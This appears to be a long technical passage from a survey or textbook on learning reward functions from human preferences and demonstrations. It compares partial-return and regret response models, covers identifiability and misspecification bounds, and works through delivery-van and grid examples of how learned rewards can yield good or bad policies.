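Here p_A is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in segment A, and p_B is the same for segment B. Suppose the policy gives the two moves in one van segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the two moves in another probabilities of 0.25 and 0.1. The products are 0.25 and 0.025, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first segment with probability 0.91. If people prefer the second, training makes the second segment's moves more probable relative to the first's.

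This method avoids errors from a separate reward model and planner, but makes it harder to compare response models. If it does better than the usual partial return method, that could be because regret describes people better or because skipping the planning step helped. Labels from a simulated regret labeller would not show which, because they fit the regret assumption by design. Even with human labels, researchers would need a third learner that assumes regret but still uses a reward model and a planner to separate the two explanations. Comparing *SP3O* with the usual method raises the same problem, because *SP3O* also learns without a reward model.

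### What else affects the score

As in the simulations, the regret learner estimated optimal values from a library of policies. For the delivery map, Knox and colleagues used 70 policies and calculated in advance how often each would lead to each kind of event from each cell. For example, a policy that crosses two ordinary cells and then delivers has a value of twice the road weight plus the destination weight. This is 48 with the true weights of −1 and 50, and 14 if the learner's current weights are −3 and 20.

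The learner estimated the optimal value as roughly the highest value that any policy in the library could achieve. This estimate is too low if the library has no good policy for the rewards being considered. The partial return model needs no such estimate, so the approximation probably made the regret model perform worse than it otherwise would have.

Training with the regret model was also unstable, as the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked. The researchers kept the weights from the point with the lowest loss, and a different stopping rule could have produced a policy that drove differently.

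The researchers tuned both learners on simulated answers for the same delivery map until each solved the task perfectly with noiseless labels, and then tuned them further with noisy ones. This treated the two models alike, but it required knowing the true rewards. An engineer who does not know them could not tune the learners this way and might get worse results from either model.

The choice of reward features limits how far a learner can compensate for a wrong response model. The partial return learner had only six weights, which were the same everywhere on the map, so it could not make cells near the destination more rewarding than distant ones. Knox and colleagues point out that a learner could instead have a separate weight for every possible move, but it would then need more answers, and its rewards would not carry over to new maps. Partial return might do better or worse with such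 features.

Even the rule for breaking ties between actions can affect the score. If a learner gives every event a reward of zero, all actions are equally good under those rewards, and a van that breaks ties at random scores exactly 0. With the same learned rewards, a van that always breaks ties by driving north could get stuck at the edge of the map and score far lower.

The algorithm that trains the policy has a larger effect in robotics, because it rarely finds the best policy for the rewards it is given. On one of the lifting datasets in Kim and colleagues' study, policies trained on the partial return model's learned rewards succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 87% for policies trained on the true reward. The learned rewards cannot have been more accurate than the true ones, so either they were easier to learn from or the difference was due to chance. Implicit Q-Learning also estimates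 values from the current state alone, while Preference Transformer's rewards can depend on earlier steps, so the policy may not reflect everything the reward model learned.

Some tasks are too easy to reveal differences between the models. On one of the walking datasets, all three learned rewards and the true reward led to scores between 107.75 and 110.39. The dataset probably contained so much good behaviour that almost any sensible reward was enough to produce a good policy.

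### Judging behaviour without a known reward

Many goals have no reward function to score against. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do a double backflip in each jump. The reward has to depend on how many rotations the robot has completed, which can't be determined from its current posture. Preference Transformer learned the double backflip, while a model whose rewards depended only on the current state and action failed. The researchers had to watch the robot to see whether it had succeeded.

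Evaluators also compared the maze policies by eye, picking the better of two attempts without knowing which reward model had produced each. Across 40 trials, they preferred Preference Transformer to both alternatives. The evaluators were again the researchers who had labelled the clips, so this is a reasonable check of whether the agent learned what they wanted, but it does not show that other people would agree.

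The evaluators skipped pairs in which both agents failed equally, which makes the size of a preference harder to interpret. Suppose one agent solves the maze 20% of the time and another 10%, and evaluators are evenly split when both succeed. The better agent then wins about 68% of the pairs they judge. If the success rates are 90% and 80%, it wins only about 55%, even though the gap is still ten percentage points.

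An evaluator's choice between policies is itself a human preference, so interpreting it requires a response model too. Suppose one policy always earns 50, and another gambles, earning 60 nine times out of ten and losing 500 otherwise, for an average of 4. An evaluator who picks the better outcome in each pair prefers the gambling policy 90% of the time, while one who knows the odds and judges the decision always prefers the safe policy. Researchers who know only how often each policy won cannot tell which is better without an assumption about what the evaluators compared.

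Inferring a policy's lead from its win rate also requires an assumption about noise. Under the logistic rule, a policy that wins 73% of its comparisons has a lead of 1 if the evaluators' rationality coefficient is 1, but a lead of 4 if it is 0.25. Results from a careful group and a careless group are therefore not directly comparable.

Researchers can make the ratings depend less on these assumptions by choosing what evaluators see. If nothing in the task is random and both policies make a complete attempt from the same starting point, partial return, regret and expected return all favour the same attempt. If chance matters, researchers could show evaluators many attempts by each policy at once, so that a rare disaster counts in proportion to how often it happens. Evaluators can still misjudge long attempts if they give striking moments extra weight, since a single stumble near the end might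 outweigh several minutes of better walking.

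## Why a model that predicts well can still produce a bad policy

Two reward functions can fit people's answers equally well but call for different behaviour. A held-out likelihood test cannot distinguish them, because both give every answer the same probability. The difference appears only when a planner maximises one of them. For example, a delivery van might deliver promptly under one reward function and drive in circles under the other.

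### What unlimited answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues call a response model identifiable if fitting it to unlimited data from a labeller who follows it always gives the right optimal policies. Suppose the labeller follows the model exactly and compares every possible pair of segments of some length infinitely often, and the learner assumes the same model. The model is identifiable if, in every task and for every segment length, every combination of reward function and discount factor with the lowest possible loss has the same optimal policies as the labeller's own.

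Regret has this property. With unlimited data, a learner reaches the lowest loss only by matching the labeller's choice probability on every pair of segments. Only optimal segments have zero regret, so a segment is optimal exactly when the labeller picks it at least half the time against every other segment. The learned reward function produces the same probabilities, so it has the same optimal segments. An action is optimal exactly when it appears in at least one optimal segment, so the learned reward function also has the same optimal actions in every state, and therefore the same optimal policies.

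The argument depends only on which segment the labeller tends to prefer, not on how strongly. It therefore holds without the logistic rule, both for noiseless answers and for any noise that leaves the lower-regret segment more likely to be chosen. But it assumes that people judge by regret, and the delivery subjects did so only roughly, giving the start of a segment about half its proper weight. It also guarantees the right policies only for the task in which people gave their answers. Differences between reward functions that did not matter on that task's map may matter on another.

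### A constant that cancels

Partial return is not identifiable in tasks where some attempts take longer than others. Suppose a learner adds a constant c to the reward for every step. If both segments have T steps, both partial returns rise by cT:

[f(A) + cT] − [f(B) + cT] = f(A) − f(B)

The choice probabilities stay the same, with or without noise, so no number of answers can reveal c.

Adding a constant to the reward for each move can reverse the goal. In the simulated delivery tasks, a van that earns 1 per move instead of losing 1 gets the most reward by never arriving.

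The constant would be harmless if every attempt had the same length, because it would add the same amount to every policy's return. The regret model avoids this problem even when lengths vary. A constant that changes which actions are optimal also changes which segments have zero regret, so adding it would make the model predict people's answers less well.

This failure occurred with human answers in the delivery study. The first round produced 1,437 answers about pairs of segments, and both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. When Knox and colleagues trained on all these answers, the regret model led to a normalised return of 0.999, which is almost optimal. The partial return model led to −12.7, far below the 0 of random driving.

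If an optimal van averages 40 and a random one −60, as in the earlier example, a score of −12.7 means an average return of −1,330. The researchers discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step to keep returns finite, so a van that drives on ordinary road forever has a return of −1,000. The score is roughly what we would expect from a van that usually avoids finishing, although the researchers do not describe its route.

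The first round also lacked other useful pairs, such as those in which only one segment ends the task. To isolate the cause, Knox and colleagues used both rounds and removed only the pairs with a segment that ends before its last move. They got the same two scores, −12.7 and 0.999, so removing these pairs was enough to make the partial return model fail.

A likelihood test on the remaining pairs would not have revealed this problem. Adding any constant to the learned rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward function that leads to prompt delivery can have the same loss as one that leads to endless driving.

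### The repair and its assumption

Setting one reward in advance fixes this problem. Knox and colleagues assumed that a van receives a reward of 0 for each step after its task ends. They included segments in which the task ends early and padded them with these zero-reward steps. A learner can then no longer add the same constant to every reward, because the reward for the padding steps must stay at 0.

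For example, one van arrives on its first move and then waits for two steps, for a partial return of 50. Another arrives on its third move, for a partial return of 48. With the true rewards, the early arrival is ahead by 2 and has a 0.88 probability of being preferred. If the learner adds 2 to the reward for every real move, the early arrival's partial return becomes 52 and the late one's becomes 54, so the probability drops to 0.12. People's choices between the two can therefore show which reward function is wrong.

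But people may value the time after the end. Suppose they think a van that has finished can start another job worth 3 per step. To them, the early arrival is worth 56, and it leads by 8 instead of 2. A learner that treats the waiting as worth 0 can fit the larger lead only with a cost of 4 per move, when the true cost is 1. A van that follows the learned rewards would hurry too much on days when no other job is waiting.

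Researchers had already dealt with the constant in other ways, often without discussing their assumptions. Knox and colleagues mention normalising the learned rewards, limiting their range, penalising large values, and making every episode the same length. Each method picks one reward function from among those that fit the answers equally well, which adds an assumption about what people want.

### A hidden gamble and a hidden discount

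As in the simulated gambles, the preferences of a noiseless partial return labeller don't reveal how large the rewards are. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action, which gives 0, and a risky one, which gives a win or −10 with equal probability.

| Reward for a win | Average of the gamble | Best action | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
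| 11 | 0.5 | Risky | Win, safe, loss | Win and loss tie, then safe |
| 9 | −0.5 | Safe | Win, safe, loss | Safe, then win and loss tie |

The partial return labeller gives the same answers in both rows, so a learner whose labeller values a win at 11 may infer a value of 9 and avoid a gamble worth taking. In economic terms, the labeller's answers reveal only an ordinal utility function, which ranks outcomes, but decisions under risk require a cardinal one, which also measures how far apart the outcomes are. The change-in-expected-return model has the same weakness because it is also based on outcomes.

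In theory, the labeller's mistakes could again reveal the sizes, but they are too rare to help. Under the logistic rule, the labeller prefers safety to a win about once in 60,000 answers if a win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9.

The failure can happen even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can end its task immediately for a reward of −2 or reach the end in two ordinary steps. If each ordinary step gives −0.5, the longer route is better because it totals −1. If each step gives −1.5, the longer route totals −3 and the agent should end the task immediately. Someone who compares single steps by partial return prefers an ordinary step to the −2 ending in both cases. Knox and colleagues describe how to build similar examples for segments of any fixed length.

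Preferences based on partial return also cannot identify the discount factor γ when segments are one step long, with or without noise. The discounted partial return is Σ γᵗ r_t, which equals r₀ when the only step has t = 0. Suppose an agent can take 10 now, or nothing now and 15 one step later. With γ = 0.5, the later reward is worth 7.5 and the agent should take the 10. With γ = 0.9, it is worth 13.5 and the agent should wait. Answers about single steps could identify the rewards 10, 0 and 15 but not γ, so the researchers have to supply it. A regret labeller's answers depend on γ even for one-step segments, because regret is calculated from optimal values, which depend on γ.

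### Small errors in the response model

In all these examples, the learner assumed the right response model. Real response models are also somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this for demonstrations instead of comparisons in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

In this setup, the reward function depends on one or more unknown numbers θ, with true value θ\*. The person chooses actions with probabilities π\*(a | s; θ), but the learner assumes the probabilities are π̃(a | s; θ). Under that assumption, the learner picks the value θ̃ that makes the observed actions most likely. The reward error is the squared distance between θ̃ and θ\*.

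The model error is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the amount by which the assumed model's expected log loss exceeds that of the true model. If a person picks one of two actions 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026

In a likelihood test with known rewards, this is the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest achievable loss. The theorems are therefore about whether a model that predicts almost as well as possible must lead to roughly the right rewards.

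In the worst case, a model that closely matches a person's behavior can still lead the learner to infer a very wrong reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions. In each case, there could be a person whose behavior differs from the model by an arbitrarily small divergence, in every state and for every value of the reward parameters θ, while the learner's reward error is more than half the largest squared distance possible between values of θ. Each observed action is also the one this person was most likely to take, so the error is not due to an unlucky sample.

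They construct such a person by placing a tiny interval around each observed action. For one chosen value of θ, the person is far more likely than the model predicts to take actions inside these intervals. Outside the intervals, and for every other θ, the person behaves as the model assumes. The intervals are so narrow that the person's behavior diverges negligibly from the model. But someone who knew about the quirk would infer the chosen θ from the observed actions, while someone relying on the model would infer θ̃. The construction works for any θ, so the chosen value can be far from θ̃.

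The theorem's factor of one half is slightly too strong. If θ lies between 0 and 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the squared error cannot exceed 0.25, but under the theorem it would exceed 0.5. A factor of one quarter avoids this problem without changing the conclusion.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and prefers high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if θ is near 0. Suppose a person with θ near 0 overvalues a tiny region around 1 by a factor of a billion. If they pick 1, the learner wrongly concludes that θ is near 1. When the region is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence is only about 0.006. But although the probability density is highest in that region, the person picks a point there less than once in a thousand times. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the result unlikely to matter in practice.

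### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Their second theorem rules out such quirks by assuming strong log-concavity. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. It can then have only one peak and no flat stretches. If this holds for both the person and the assumed model, then

expected ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

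The average here is over the states that the person visits, at the true θ\*, so errors elsewhere do not count.

With unlimited data, the reasoning is simple. Let d be the distance between θ̃ and θ\*. The learner chose θ̃ because it has the lowest loss under the assumed model, and this loss bends upwards at a rate of at least c. The loss at θ\* is therefore higher by at least (c/2)d². But it exceeds the lowest achievable loss only by the KL divergence, and the loss at θ̃ cannot be below the lowest achievable. So (c/2)d² is at most the divergence, which gives the bound. (The last step of the published proof treats a term as a KL divergence although it is not one, but this argument reaches the same result.)

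The bound on the squared distance between the learned and true parameters is proportional to the divergence, so a researcher has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the guaranteed distance.

The guarantee weakens as c shrinks, and c can be tiny even for the logistic rule. Suppose θ is the difference in reward between two actions, and a person picks the better one with probability p. The curve bends at a rate of p(1 − p), which shrinks as the choice becomes more certain. The table shows the bound for a divergence of 0.02.

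| Range of θ | Smallest c | Bound on the squared error | Largest possible squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.105 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.0066 | 6.0 | 25 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.000045 | 881 | 100 |

In the last row the bound is larger than any possible error, so it guarantees nothing. This happens because someone who nearly always picks the better action provides little evidence about how much better it is.

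The assumption can also fail. Hong and colleagues explain it intuitively as meaning that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive again. They give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where moving up from the centre is optimal when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

A more common problem arises when θ has several components. On a map without sheep, the penalty for hitting a sheep does not affect the probability of any action, so the curve is flat in that direction and c is zero. The constant shift causes the same kind of problem for comparisons. The loss does not change as the constant grows, so the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only one θ fits the data best, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

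### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Their experiments tested whether reward errors stay small under more natural biases. The first set used three 8-by-4 grids. An agent could reach a goal worth 3, stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, or get trapped in lava. It had a 30% chance of moving in a direction it had not chosen. The learner had to infer the goal's value, which it assumed was between 1 and 4.

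One kind of simulated demonstrator underestimated the chance of going astray, so it took dangerous routes to the goal. Another was short-sighted and preferred the waypoint. The researchers gradually increased each bias while the learner kept assuming an unbiased, noisily optimal person. In all three grids, a small KL divergence led to a small reward error, and as the divergence increased, the error grew less than proportionally.

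These results are more informative than the accompanying theory, whose bounds on the divergence each bias can cause can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the formula gives a bound of 750 nats for a total error of only 0.01 in the believed transition probabilities. By comparison, a model that guesses evenly among five actions has a loss of 1.6 nats.

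The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game. The reward error again rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

For the last experiment, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a version with simpler controls and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a learner that assumed near-optimal play, then gradually mixed in more of the imitated human behaviour. As the assumed model approached the human one, the divergence and the reward error both fell.

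This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The assumed model moved straight towards the right answer, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another that used to offset it. The "human" was also a single network fitted to ten people, so the test does not show how well the learner would do with any one of them. Finally, every experiment had only one unknown number, so the flat directions that cause trouble when a reward function has many unknowns were unlikely to arise.

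### Why a small reward error can be costly

The theorem bounds the error in θ but not the loss in performance. Hong and colleagues explain that people usually infer rewards to use them in new environments, and in some environments a small error causes a large loss. One cannot bound that loss without knowing the new environment.

In the delivery task, for example, each coin's reward just cancels the penalty for a move along the road, and coins stay in place after the van reaches them. Suppose the learner estimates a coin at 1.1 instead of 1 and gets every other weight right, for a squared error of only 0.01. The van may drive perfectly on a map with no two coins close together, but if two coins are next to each other, the learned weights give it a net reward of 0.1 per move for going back and forth between them, so it never makes the delivery. A policy can also get into such a situation without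 a new map, by drifting during training towards behaviour that nobody has compared.

Large parameter errors can also be harmless. Doubling every reward may move θ a long way, but it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

A learner can correctly model how a person chooses but be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

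In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what the person prefers. Suppose a person who dislikes lava can take only two routes, one with eight cells of lava and one with ten, and picks the one with eight. The robot wrongly assumes that the other available routes had two and five cells. It concludes that the person chose the route with the most lava, and so infers that the person likes lava.

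Freedman and colleagues measured how often such errors matter in four grids of 20 by 20 cells with lava and a goal. They simulated a person who always picked the best available demonstration, and compared a robot that assumed the correct options for that person with one that assumed the wrong options. The table shows the average return lost by assuming the wrong options, over 24 tests per row.

| Could the person choose the best demonstration? | Options the robot assumed | Mean loss of return |
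|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of them, and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of them, and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of them, and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of them, and others | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the robot usually ended up with an equally good policy. The high average in the last row came from a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. This is the only row in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot considers, as in the lava example.

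The first two rows cancel because swapping the person's options with those the robot assumes turns one case into the other and reverses the sign of the loss. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero whenever the person would make the same choice from either set and each case is as likely as its swapped version. They suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst case less likely.

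That advice doesn't always help. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. As a result, the robot inferred a badly wrong reward function, and its return fell by 0.666.

This problem mainly affects demonstrations, because in a comparison the learner knows which two clips the person saw. It can also affect comparisons if the person overlooks part of a clip.

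### How much misspecification a learner can tolerate

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors in a model of human behaviour still leave the inferred reward function good enough. They consider two standards. The first requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same optimal policies, and the second, which is stricter, requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

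Two reward functions provably rank all policies alike exactly when one can turn the first into the second using only three kinds of change: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward, and potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state with a high Φ and loses it on leaving, so no policy gains an advantage.

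In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same two researchers measure how different two reward functions are after removing these harmless changes. They argue that the ordinary distance used by Hong and colleagues is misleading. A reward function and its exact opposite rank policies in reverse order, but multiplying both by a small enough number makes the distance between them arbitrarily small. The new measure is zero only if the two functions rank all policies the same way, and it never exceeds 1.

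By this standard, a learner can tolerate any error in the rationality coefficient, because the error changes only the scale of the rewards. But Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards can guarantee a good result after even a slight error in the observed behaviour. Suppose one person prefers left and picks it 50.1% of the time, while another prefers right and picks left 49.9% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to confuse the two. This may do little harm if neither person cares much about the direction, but it could do a lot if they care strongly and choose carelessly, which would produce the same percentages.

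Under the standard models of behaviour, a learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can still have a very large reward error, even if the assumed value is almost right. Suppose it assumes 0.99. Its learned reward can include a potential of 5,000 at one crossroads, which adds 4,950 on entry and subtracts 5,000 on leaving. The penalty comes one step later, so discounting by 0.99 reduces it to 4,950. The two cancel, and the learner's predictions stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.98, the discounted penalty is only 4,900, so each visit gains 50, as much as a delivery. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about where actions lead.

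Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small error in the discount factor led to a small reward error. The two results are compatible because the papers allow different sets of reward functions. Skalse and Abate let the learner choose any reward function, including one with a huge potential at a crossroads, which the data neither support nor rule out. Hong and colleagues assumed that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments the learner could change only the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad.

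Learning the model of behaviour from the same data does not remove the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that a single dataset cannot determine both a person's rewards and how the person acts on them, even if the learner favours simple explanations. Restricting the reward functions that the learner may consider is more promising. The delivery learner, for instance, had six weights that applied everywhere on the map, so it could not have put a potential on a single crossroads. Skalse and Abate point out that this helps only if the learner can still choose the true reward function.

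## Why a wrong model can still produce a good policy

A learner can also reach a good policy with a wrong response model. Knox and colleagues (2023) examine a learner that assumes people choose by partial return when they actually choose by regret. The learner ends up with an approximation of the optimal advantage function and treats it as a reward function. If the approximation were exact, planning with it would lead to the same optimal policies as planning with the true rewards.

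### One formula for both models

Partial return and regret are both sums of a function g over the steps of a segment, where g is the reward for partial return and the optimal advantage for regret. A learner that can give g any value therefore approximates whichever function people actually use, even if it was built for the other one.

A van is on a road with two cells before the destination, Near and Far. From Near, the van can deliver, which gives a reward of 50 and ends the task, or back up to Far. From Far, it can drive forward to Near or wait. Every other action besides delivery has a reward of −1. The optimal value is 50 at Near and 49 at Far. An action's advantage is its reward plus the value afterwards, minus the value before.

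| Cell | Action | Reward | Value afterwards | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Deliver | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Near | Back up | −1 | 49 | −2 |
| Far | Drive forward | −1 | 50 | 0 |
| Far | Wait | −1 | 49 | −1 |

Someone who chooses by regret prefers driving forward to waiting 73% of the time, because the advantage of driving forward is higher by 1. A learner that assumes partial return therefore assigns driving forward a reward 1 higher than waiting. The true rewards are equal, so the learned difference in reward is actually the difference in advantage.

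This seems to happen in practice. Marklund and Van Roy cite results from Christiano and colleagues' original system, in which the rewards learned under the partial return assumption partly reflected future rewards.

### Why the optimal policy survives

Suppose the planner uses the last column of the table as its rewards. From Far, driving forward and delivering earns 0 + 0 = 0. Waiting once first earns −1, and backing up along the way lowers the total by 2. The best plan is still to deliver promptly, even though delivery now earns no reward.

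The same proof works for any task. No action has a positive advantage, so no plan can earn more than 0. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of 0, so the agent can always earn 0 by choosing such actions. The highest possible return from every state is therefore 0, and an agent gets it only by choosing a zero-advantage action every time. These actions are the ones that were optimal under the true rewards. The planner's discount factor doesn't change this, because discounting 0 still gives 0.

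There is one exception in tasks without discounting. In the delivery task, moving between two adjacent coins carries no penalty, so both moves can have an advantage of 0, and a van that breaks ties badly could go back and forth forever. The proof defines an optimal policy by its individual actions, so this behavior counts as optimal. A discount factor slightly below 1 solves the problem because delay then lowers the return.

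The optimal advantage is also an unusually convenient reward. It is the true reward after potential shaping, with the optimal value of each state as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended this potential in 1999 because it makes the remaining learning problem easy. When a van is at Far, for example, comparing the next advantages is enough to show that driving forward is better than waiting, while the true rewards require looking further ahead.

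Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error. They first learned the advantages from 100,000 noiseless answers by a regret labeller. Q-learning improved faster when rewarded with these learned advantages than with the true rewards, and faster still with the exact advantages (p < 0.00003 for both). But the setup may have favoured the advantages. The researchers had tuned Q-learning on learned advantages, and they started every value estimate at 0, which is already correct for the best action when the rewards are exact advantages.

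An agent that has the advantages does not need Q-learning. It can act greedily, choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Knox and colleagues report that this did better than every method with a reinforcement learning step.

### Why held-out likelihood cannot separate the models

If g can take any value for any action in any state, the partial return and regret models learn the same g and give the same probability to every answer, including the held-out ones, so more data cannot distinguish them. Kim and colleagues' partial return network also gave each state and action its own value, so calling it a regret model would not change its likelihood.

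The delivery study avoided the tie because the researchers knew the true rewards and had only the scale left to fit.

Without known rewards, researchers can tell the models apart only by restricting g. One restriction comes from the definition of regret, under which the best action in every state has an advantage of 0. Suppose people compare delivering from Near with driving forward from Far. Both actions are optimal, so people who choose by regret pick each half the time. People who choose by partial return nearly always pick the delivery, because its partial return is higher by 51. An unrestricted g can fit either group, but a g whose highest value in every state is 0 can fit only the people who choose by regret.

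If the restricted model predicts clearly worse than the unrestricted one, people probably do not choose by regret. If the two predict equally well, people may choose by regret, or they may choose by partial return under a reward function whose maximum happens to be 0 in every state.

Researchers can also make steps share weights. In the delivery task, every ordinary road cell gives the same reward, whichever direction the van drives. Under partial return, g must therefore be the same whether the van drives towards the destination or away from it on ordinary road. Under regret, the same weights give the two moves different values of g. The models still predict different choices after the learner has fitted the weights, but the comparison is only fair if the shared features describe what people care about.

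### Where the luck ends

A learned advantage function contains errors, so its highest value in a state may not be 0. As with partial return, adding a constant to every step doesn't change the likelihood, so people's answers may not determine the zero point. Suppose the learner gets all the differences in the two-cell example right but adds 1.5 to every value.

| Cell | Action | Exact advantage | Learned value |
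|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Deliver | 0 | 1.5 |
| Near | Back up | −2 | −0.5 |
| Far | Drive forward | 0 | 1.5 |
| Far | Wait | −1 | 0.5 |

A van that acts greedily still drives forward and delivers, because these actions have the highest values in their cells. A planner that treats the values as rewards never delivers, because it gets only 3 for delivering promptly but 0.5 for every turn it waits.

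Knox and colleagues call a segment that starts and ends in the same state a loop. If nothing in the task is random and there is no discounting, the planner's behaviour depends on the loop with the highest total reward. If this total is positive, the planner never ends the task, because it can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop. If it is negative, the planner ends the task, because going on forever would make its reward fall without limit.

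A loop with a negative value can even correct a mistake. Suppose the learned values are −0.5 for driving forward, −0.2 for waiting and −0.3 for delivering. A greedy van waits at Far forever because −0.2 is higher than −0.5. A planner drives forward and delivers, because that totals −0.8 once, while waiting adds −0.2 every turn.

From this reasoning, Knox and colleagues predicted which method would do at least as well as the other.

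| Highest loop total | Best to end the task | Best to continue forever |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Acting greedily | Planning with the values as rewards |
| Negative | Planning with the values as rewards | Acting greedily |

(Their printed table has the two rows the other way round, which contradicts their own explanation.)

They checked the prediction on 90 grids, three or five cells high and one or two wide. The best policy was to end the task in 60 of them and to keep moving forever in the other 30. They varied the number of preferences, the segment length and whether the labels were noisy, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of the other 75. In the remaining two, both methods were near-optimal.

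This strongly supports the mechanism, but the researchers seem to have formed the hypothesis while studying the same 90 grids. They also do not know what makes the highest loop total positive or negative, so an engineer cannot predict the direction of the error.

A planner that ends the task may still end it badly. Suppose a van is five moves from the destination and right next to a sheep, and the learner has subtracted 25 from every advantage. Hitting the sheep ends the task and has a true advantage of −96, which becomes −121. The five optimal moves to the destination each have a true advantage of 0, so they now total −125, and the planner hits the sheep instead.

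### Anchoring the values at zero

The remedy, which also worked for partial return in the delivery study, is to train on segments that end early and pad them with steps that have a fixed value of 0. These steps take place in an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever once the task ends.

In the two-cell example, one segment drives forward and then delivers, while another delivers and then spends one step in the absorbing state. Both are optimal, so a regret labeller picks each half the time. If the learner has added 1.5 to every real step, the first segment scores 3 and the second 1.5, so the predicted probability of picking the first is 0.82 instead of 0.5. The prediction is correct only if the added constant is 0.

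Knox and colleagues tested the remedy on 30 random grids with a regret labeller. Without segments that end early, planning with the learned values as rewards led to poor performance. Including them improved it significantly at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 preferences. With noiseless labels, the p-values for the larger datasets were below 0.0007. Acting greedily was hardly affected either way. (The caption of their plot swaps the two methods, but the main text and the appendix make clear which one improved.)

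The remedy also moved the highest learned value in each state closer to 0. When the researchers instead subtracted each state's highest value to make the maximum exactly 0, planning gave the same results as acting greedily in all 90 small grids.

They nevertheless advise against this subtraction because it assumes that people choose by regret. If people choose by partial return, the learned values of driving forward and waiting at Far are both −1. The subtraction changes both to 0 and lowers the value of delivering from 50 to 0, so the van no longer has a reason to leave Far. Adding absorbing states doesn't require assuming either response model.

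Knox and colleagues were more cautious in the 2024 version than in their first one. They call the remedy an "uncommon modification" of how researchers gather data, and write that mistaking the learned advantage for a reward works in tasks of varying length only with this modification. Even then, the mistake can add an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task. In their slides, they advise against using the learned advantage as a reward, but add that the results are less bad than they had expected.

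Giving every episode the same length also makes a constant error added to every reward harmless, but errors that vary from place to place can still affect the policy. If the highest learned value is 0.3 in one part of a building and −0.2 in another, a robot that treats these values as rewards may stay in the first part even though its task is in the second.

The experiments on advantages used simulated labellers, so they show what would happen if people chose exactly by regret. In the delivery study, the partial return learner probably succeeded with human answers because it learned reasonably accurate rewards rather than advantages. Its six weights could not distinguish driving towards the destination from driving away from it on the same kind of road, so it could not have represented the optimal advantage even with perfect data.

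### Several response models can lead to the same policy

Regret is not the only response model that a partial return learner can survive. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, the rewards in a clip plus their own estimate V of what will follow. If both clips in every pair start in the same state, subtracting the start value from both scores changes no predictions. The score is then a sum over steps of

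g = r + V(s′) − V(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. This is potential shaping with V as the potential. In an undiscounted task that has to end, it preserves the optimal policies as long as people expect nothing after the end. V itself can be badly wrong.

For example, suppose a labeller believes that Far is worth 52 and Near 48. The table shows the values that fit the labeller's choices between two-step clips, after absorbing states fix the zero point.

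| Cell | Action | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Deliver | 50 + 0 − 48 = 2 |
| Near | Back up | −1 + 52 − 48 = 3 |
| Far | Drive forward | −1 + 48 − 52 = −5 |
| Far | Wait | −1 + 52 − 52 = −1 |

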